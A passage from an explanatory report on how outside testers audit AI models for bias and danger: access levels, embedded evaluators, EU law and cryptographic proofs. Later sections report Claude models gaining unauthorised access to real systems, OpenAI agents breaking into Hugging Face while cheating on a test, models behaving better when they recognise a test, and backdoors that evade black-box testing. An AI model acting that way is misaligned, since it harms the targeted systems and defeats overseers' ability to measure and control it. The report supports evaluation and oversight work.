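Several methods that reduce the number of queries in an audit give no protection against this. Yan and Zhang call their audits manipulation-proof, but their certificates protect only against a provider that changes its model after an honest audit. That is still valuable because, without the certificates, an auditor might query a random half of one group and miss later changes to the other half. A flexible enough model can repeat all the answers the auditor saw and change the rest, which could move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage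 points.

The certificates don't cover a provider that lies during the audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) criticises efficient auditing methods for assuming consistent answers. It also cites a finding that when providers manipulate their answers, some models are harder to audit, and choosing queries cleverly can't make up for the difference. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) compares methods under a fixed query budget, because auditors usually have to agree on a budget with the platform beforehand. The platform therefore knows that an audit is coming.

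Ajarra and Basu allow for some lying. Their robust auditor queries many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. In one test, the provider falsified answers with 40% probability, and the auditor's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. With an audit by reconstruction, the error rose from zero to 0.074, and the provider concealed its bias in 20% of runs.

This robustness requires more queries. For a plan of 1,000 comparisons and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives 34 repetitions of each comparison if the provider falsifies 10% of answers, and 530 if it falsifies 40%, even when similar pairs always behave alike. The guarantee also holds only if the provider falsifies fewer than half of its answers, and a provider that has recognised the auditor has no obvious reason to stay below that limit.

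Godinot and colleagues also describe earlier work in which an auditor who knows something about the correct answers can detect manipulation, as long as the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. For example, a lender can't safely invent decisions for applicants if the auditor holds some of their repayment records. Without such records, the auditor needs another way to stop the provider from predicting which false answers would be caught.

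Godinot and colleagues' solution, R²esPIR, lets the provider know that an audit is under way but hides which answers the auditor retrieves. The auditor submits a large set of candidates, and the provider commits to an answer for each. The auditor then fetches the answers it wants by private information retrieval. In effect, it sends an encrypted list of 0s with a single 1 at the position of the answer it wants. The provider combines this list with all its answers and returns an encrypted result without learning which answer the auditor chose.

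In the earlier audit of 400 people, changing two answers was enough to hide one excess point. If the auditor instead draws the 400 at random from 4,000 candidates, half from each group, the provider would have to change 20 answers to remove one point across all the candidates, and the sample could still show a larger gap by chance. With a limit of ten points, a true gap of 11 and about half the applicants approved, the provider would need to change roughly 175 answers to be 95% sure of passing.

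That makes the cheating much easier to detect. If the auditor can compare 100 of the candidates with the answers ordinary customers receive, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of 175 changes among 4,000, up from 39% with two changes among 400. Hiding the selection doesn't make a small audit more precise, though. An honest provider with a true gap of 11 points would still pass this test by luck about 42% of the time.

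Godinot and colleagues assume a regulator that can require the provider to take part, so the method doesn't help an outsider without that power. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls it an open problem to design audits that can withstand advanced manipulation, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) calls the contest between faking compliance and detecting it an arms race. R²esPIR also needs some genuine answers for comparison. The auditor can collect these through the provider's public service, but the auditor then faces the same defences against copying as everyone else.

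## Ways to give testers access without exposing the model

A provider that knows who a tester is can relax a defence for that tester and keep it in place for everyone else. It can raise a cap, promise not to close the tester's account, return scores or reasoning that it hides from customers, or let the tester work on its premises. Cryptography may also let a provider prove the result of an audit without showing the tester any individual answers.

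### Higher quotas for vetted researchers

Providers can give a larger query allowance to researchers whose identity they have checked. This raises the rate limit but leaves other defences unchanged, which is enough for many audits. The two-group test that takes a month at 100 queries a day takes under eight hours at 10,000 a day.

For a small lending classifier, any quota large enough for an audit is also large enough for copying, so the provider has to rely on a contract. For a language model, the provider can also limit the length of the answers. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues took 144,144 queries per model, close to the size of the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic alleged, but each answer was only "yes" or "no". A quota of 150,000 queries with at most five tokens per answer would allow the whole audit and release at most 750,000 tokens. With answers of 1,000 tokens, a distiller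 could collect 200 times as much text from the same number of queries. A tester looking for dangerous medical advice needs long answers and would have to negotiate a different limit.

The provider decides who qualifies. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give selected researchers free credits. These pay for queries but do not in themselves exempt anyone from filters or bans.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

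The 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues that described researchers' accounts being suspended also proposed a safe harbour with a legal and a technical part. In the legal part, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows published rules on disclosing flaws, and would have to judge good faith by those rules rather than at their own discretion. In the technical part, independent reviewers, such as universities, would approve researchers in advance to protect their accounts, and anyone who still lost an account could appeal.

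A promise not to ban or sue testers does not lift query caps or restore missing scores. A copier could pose as a researcher, but the provider can compare the traffic with the approved study plan. For example, a request for 50,000 worked solutions in mathematics would not fit a plan to submit 50,000 fictitious loan applications. This check is weak for small classifiers, because submitting the applications may be enough to copy the model.

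Companies have only partly adopted the idea. OpenAI widened its legal protection for researchers, and the European code of practice, discussed below, contains a similar promise for some evaluators.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to handle flaws after testers find them, including a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every company affected. The form records which version of the system failed, how serious the flaw is and how common it is. Recording how common a flaw is matters for bias because a parity gap can't be seen in a single bad answer.

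Flaw reports do not remove any technical defences. They can also help people trying to copy a model, because a report on how to extract hidden reasoning can be used as instructions for doing it. Coordinated disclosure lets companies fix the weakness before publication, as happened when independent researchers found ways to recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

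### The case against black-box testing

Even unlimited queries may not be enough for some tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues built on their argument in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Testers can't efficiently sample all the inputs a model might receive, so the results depend on which ones they think to try. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

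Suppose a model has fifty yes-or-no features and misbehaves on exactly one combination of them. There are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, so a million random queries have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. A tester who can see the model's internal calculations can look for signs of the trigger directly. That search may fail too, but it doesn't depend on trying the right combination by chance.

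Apollo Research adds that models can recognise a test and behave better during it. It cites an Anthropic study that used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into readable text. The text showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the ability to fine-tune, and the intermediate activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer). If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent tool. In general, it wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

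This case is strong for deception and hidden triggers but much weaker for a parity gap. There, Goyal and colleagues gained more from extra queries than from access to scores and internal layers. A provider that refuses to open its model to an auditor of lending decisions may therefore do little harm if it allows enough queries.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access arrangements into three levels, AL1 to AL3, so that companies and evaluators can state clearly what they are offering or asking for. The levels also cover information about the model and time to test it, but the table shows only the access to the model itself and what a dishonest evaluator could take from it.

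| Level | What the evaluator gets | Main copying risk |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, raw chain of thought, earlier versions from training, versions without safety training, safety filters that can be switched off | Collecting the reasoning as training data |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, responses of the safety filters | Working out the model's size and parts of its design |
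| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients (which show how each weight affects the output), complete token scores, full access to the safety filters | Reconstructing layers or, in extreme cases, weights |

Even AL1 gives testers much more access than an ordinary account. But the levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they suit bias audits poorly. Someone testing how a name affects a CV's chance of a "yes" needs log-probabilities, which are only available from AL2, but does not need a version without safety training. Charnock and colleagues allow for such cases by treating the list as a menu, so companies need not offer the same level in every respect.

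They think leading companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. That seems reasonable for log-probabilities if the provider also keeps a cap on queries. Carlini and colleagues used up to 20 million queries, far more than an audit needs, to extract the last layer of OpenAI's smallest model from a short list of probabilities. Complete scores, which AL3 includes, reveal much more. They can expose the size of the hidden state after only a few thousand prompts. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent a serious audit, so the provider has to trust the evaluator.

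All three levels assume at least 20 business days of testing, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time helps little without a higher quota, because at 100 queries a day the basic parity test takes more than four weeks.

As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model, according to the same paper. The levels are a proposal that no company has to use, and the company still chooses the evaluator and the level of access.

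### Secure environments and what can still leak

Evaluators can examine a model closely without receiving a copy of it. In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the evaluator's software requests specific measurements through a special API. Evaluators can do more sensitive work on the provider's premises, with document rooms, escorts and company computers. Charnock and colleagues list other safeguards used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files a task requires, and a record of every file opened.

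A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware that can keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. An evaluator could run a confidential test on a provider's confidential model inside the enclave, and the evaluator and provider would see only the result. This would also stop the provider from learning the test questions and training its model on them. But all parties still have to be online at the same time, and the tools are still inconvenient for large computations.

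Some developers of language models already give testers supervised access. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, says it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025 using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought through an API, along with a "railfree" version of the model. OpenAI thus gave one evaluator access to reasoning that it kept hidden from customers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

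Even the most secure room can't prevent evaluators from remembering what they saw. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Barring evaluators from working for competitors would reduce this risk but also shrink the small pool of people able to do the work.

Evaluators can also be easier targets than the companies they examine. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left open by mistake. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either case. A stolen key could do far more damage if it gave access to the raw reasoning of an unreleased model, which gives some support to the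 objection that every additional evaluator is another way in.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 raised a different security concern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A third-party evaluation environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them only under new conditions. Partners must normally cut the test environment off from the internet, keep API keys outside it, and monitor each run in real time. They should also have the model try to escape the environment before the test, under close human supervision.

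Such precautions cost money and require expertise, so they favour large evaluators. They are reasonable for a model trying to break into computers, but would be excessive for one answering "yes" or "no" to loan applications. Anthropic applies them only to partners who use models with reduced cyber safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

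OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught incidents like this one, because they arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which testers cannot learn by querying a public API.

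Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Of these, the architecture would interest someone copying the model most. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

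These terms apply to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them.

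| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff, highest tier | NDTV |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Lowest tier | NDTV |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models | Early stage, limited access | NDTV |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Six staff for four months | Apollo Research |
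| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Transluce |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Two assessments | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Mowshowitz |

Goodfire's work may be an early example of an outside company studying the internals of a closed model, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

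The dispute is mostly about who may talk to whom. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

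Staff interviews matter because employees know where the problems are. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessment, but an assessor who can question only approved employees may miss those blind spots.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable.

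Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed along with two other safety employees, accused the company of quietly retreating from its promise of "employee-like access". OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Korbak has obvious reasons to be critical, but the published restrictions support his complaint that the programme falls short of the promise.

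None of the announced tasks concerns bias in hiring, lending or similar decisions. The programmes let a few organisations examine the most serious hazards, and could lead to better public reports about them. They do not help a university group that has lost access to token probabilities or fears losing its account.

### Access backed by European law

Under European law, access does not depend wholly on a provider's goodwill. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission may do so when the provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

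The Commission's power under Article 92 became enforceable on 2 August 2026, so any record of its use is still short. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore override caps, filters and terms of service that would stop an ordinary tester. But Article 92 does not give outside researchers the right to start an evaluation, and it does not cover a bank's lending classifier, which is not a general-purpose model.

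The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they look for independent evaluators early enough and can't find any who are qualified.

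The code requires "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues interpret as at least AL1. They also read the code's guideline of at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. Apollo Research notes that the code's standard for a company's own evaluators includes activations, gradients and token scores where appropriate, and wants official guidance on what outside evaluators should get.

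After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. They normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only the evaluators a company has selected.

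The code concentrates on weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An auditor who suspects that a model marks down CVs with certain names would have a much weaker claim to this access than one who studies whether the model can help build a weapon.

Researchers have a more direct right to data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law. The article applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If it approves them, the platform must provide the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would endanger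 its security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to make them.

The detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025. The requests can cover information about how a recommendation system works, which might have helped the researchers whose TikTok accounts kept disappearing. Article 40 also requires platforms to let eligible researchers use publicly accessible data without this vetting. In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing such access. X's terms of service, for example, banned automated collection.

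Article 40 gives researchers a right to data from platforms, not a general right to query a language model. It would cover a chatbot only if the Commission designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. It normally doesn't cover a lender's or employer's model.

### Proofs about a hidden model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can convince an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights and a random number. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the provider can't later swap in a different model because it wouldn't match the string.

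After that, the auditor chooses the test applicants, say 1,560 men and 1,560 women. The provider runs the committed model on all of them, counts the approvals, and produces a mathematical proof that it did both correctly. If the model approved 780 men and 702 women, the auditor learns that the gap is five percentage points but sees no individual decision. The provider has to commit first because, if it knew the applicants beforehand, it could commit to a model that treats those particular people fairly.

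The auditor receives two numbers between 0 and 1,560, which carry at most about 21 bits of information, compared with up to 3,120 bits for the 3,120 individual decisions. Repeated audits could still leak the decisions one at a time. If an auditor submits the same list twice with one man added, the change in the total reveals whether the model approved him. The provider would have to limit how often the auditor can change the list, or how small the changes can be.

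A proof about one model is of little use if customers get answers from another. To show that customers are getting the audited model, the provider can attach a commitment to every answer. Customers then pick answers to check, and the provider proves that the audited model produced them. If a provider used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. This would make fairwashing much harder, because the provider would have to choose its answers before knowing which ones customers would check.

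Proving a model's calculations takes far more computation than doing them. A logistic regression with fifty features needs about 156,000 multiplications for this whole audit, while a language model with 14 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion to produce one token. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy-preserving tools, including these proofs, will have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current programmes depend on contracts and supervision instead.

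Small classifiers are a more promising place to start, and query caps protect them least. A bank could prove to a regulator the size of the gap in its approval rates between groups without answering any outside queries. But someone has to define the property to be proved, and a proof about approval rates would not reveal an unexpected defect that a tester might have found. It also would not show whether the test applicants resemble the bank's real ones.

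### Who chooses the testers

In most of these arrangements, the provider decides who gets access. It can reject known critics, choose evaluators who want its business, or limit access to questions it expects to answer well. A provider that knows when testing will start also has time to prepare.

Commercial ties already make this a practical concern. Accenture was running a joint business group with Anthropic before Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and mentions an open letter in which evaluators opposed such significant business ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system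 for funding independent evaluation.

Some of the companies' own rules address evaluators' conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would pay for their own work. These rules reduce the financial pressure on an evaluator, but the provider still chooses the evaluator.

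Longpre and colleagues would have independent reviewers choose which testers get access, and the Digital Services Act gives that choice to a regulator. Either approach would make it harder for a company to exclude critics. Both may still favour established academics over journalists or people a model has harmed, because universities can most easily vouch for their own staff.

Publishing the criteria for selection, as the EU code requires, is a weaker remedy, because a company can apply good criteria selectively. It would help if companies also published how many people applied and whom they accepted. Suppose 20 teams qualify, five have criticised the company, and the company admits four. A fair lottery would leave out all five critics 28% of the time, so one such result doesn't prove bias, but four such results in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

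An evaluator who must accept the provider's limits can at least tell readers what they were. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to it essential to the pilot. METR proposed similar terms to developers in October, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. Companies had resisted such terms. According to NDTV, Reuters reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's agreement gives METR considerably more freedom than the one with OpenAI, which had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

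Disclosure doesn't stop a provider from preparing for an evaluator it has invited. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims, which at least makes it harder for the provider to steer them towards an easier question. For bias audits, the best protection is to compare the answers given to a known auditor with those given to ordinary accounts. Someone therefore has to keep testing through the public interface, under its caps, filters and bans, even when the provider has given other testers special access.
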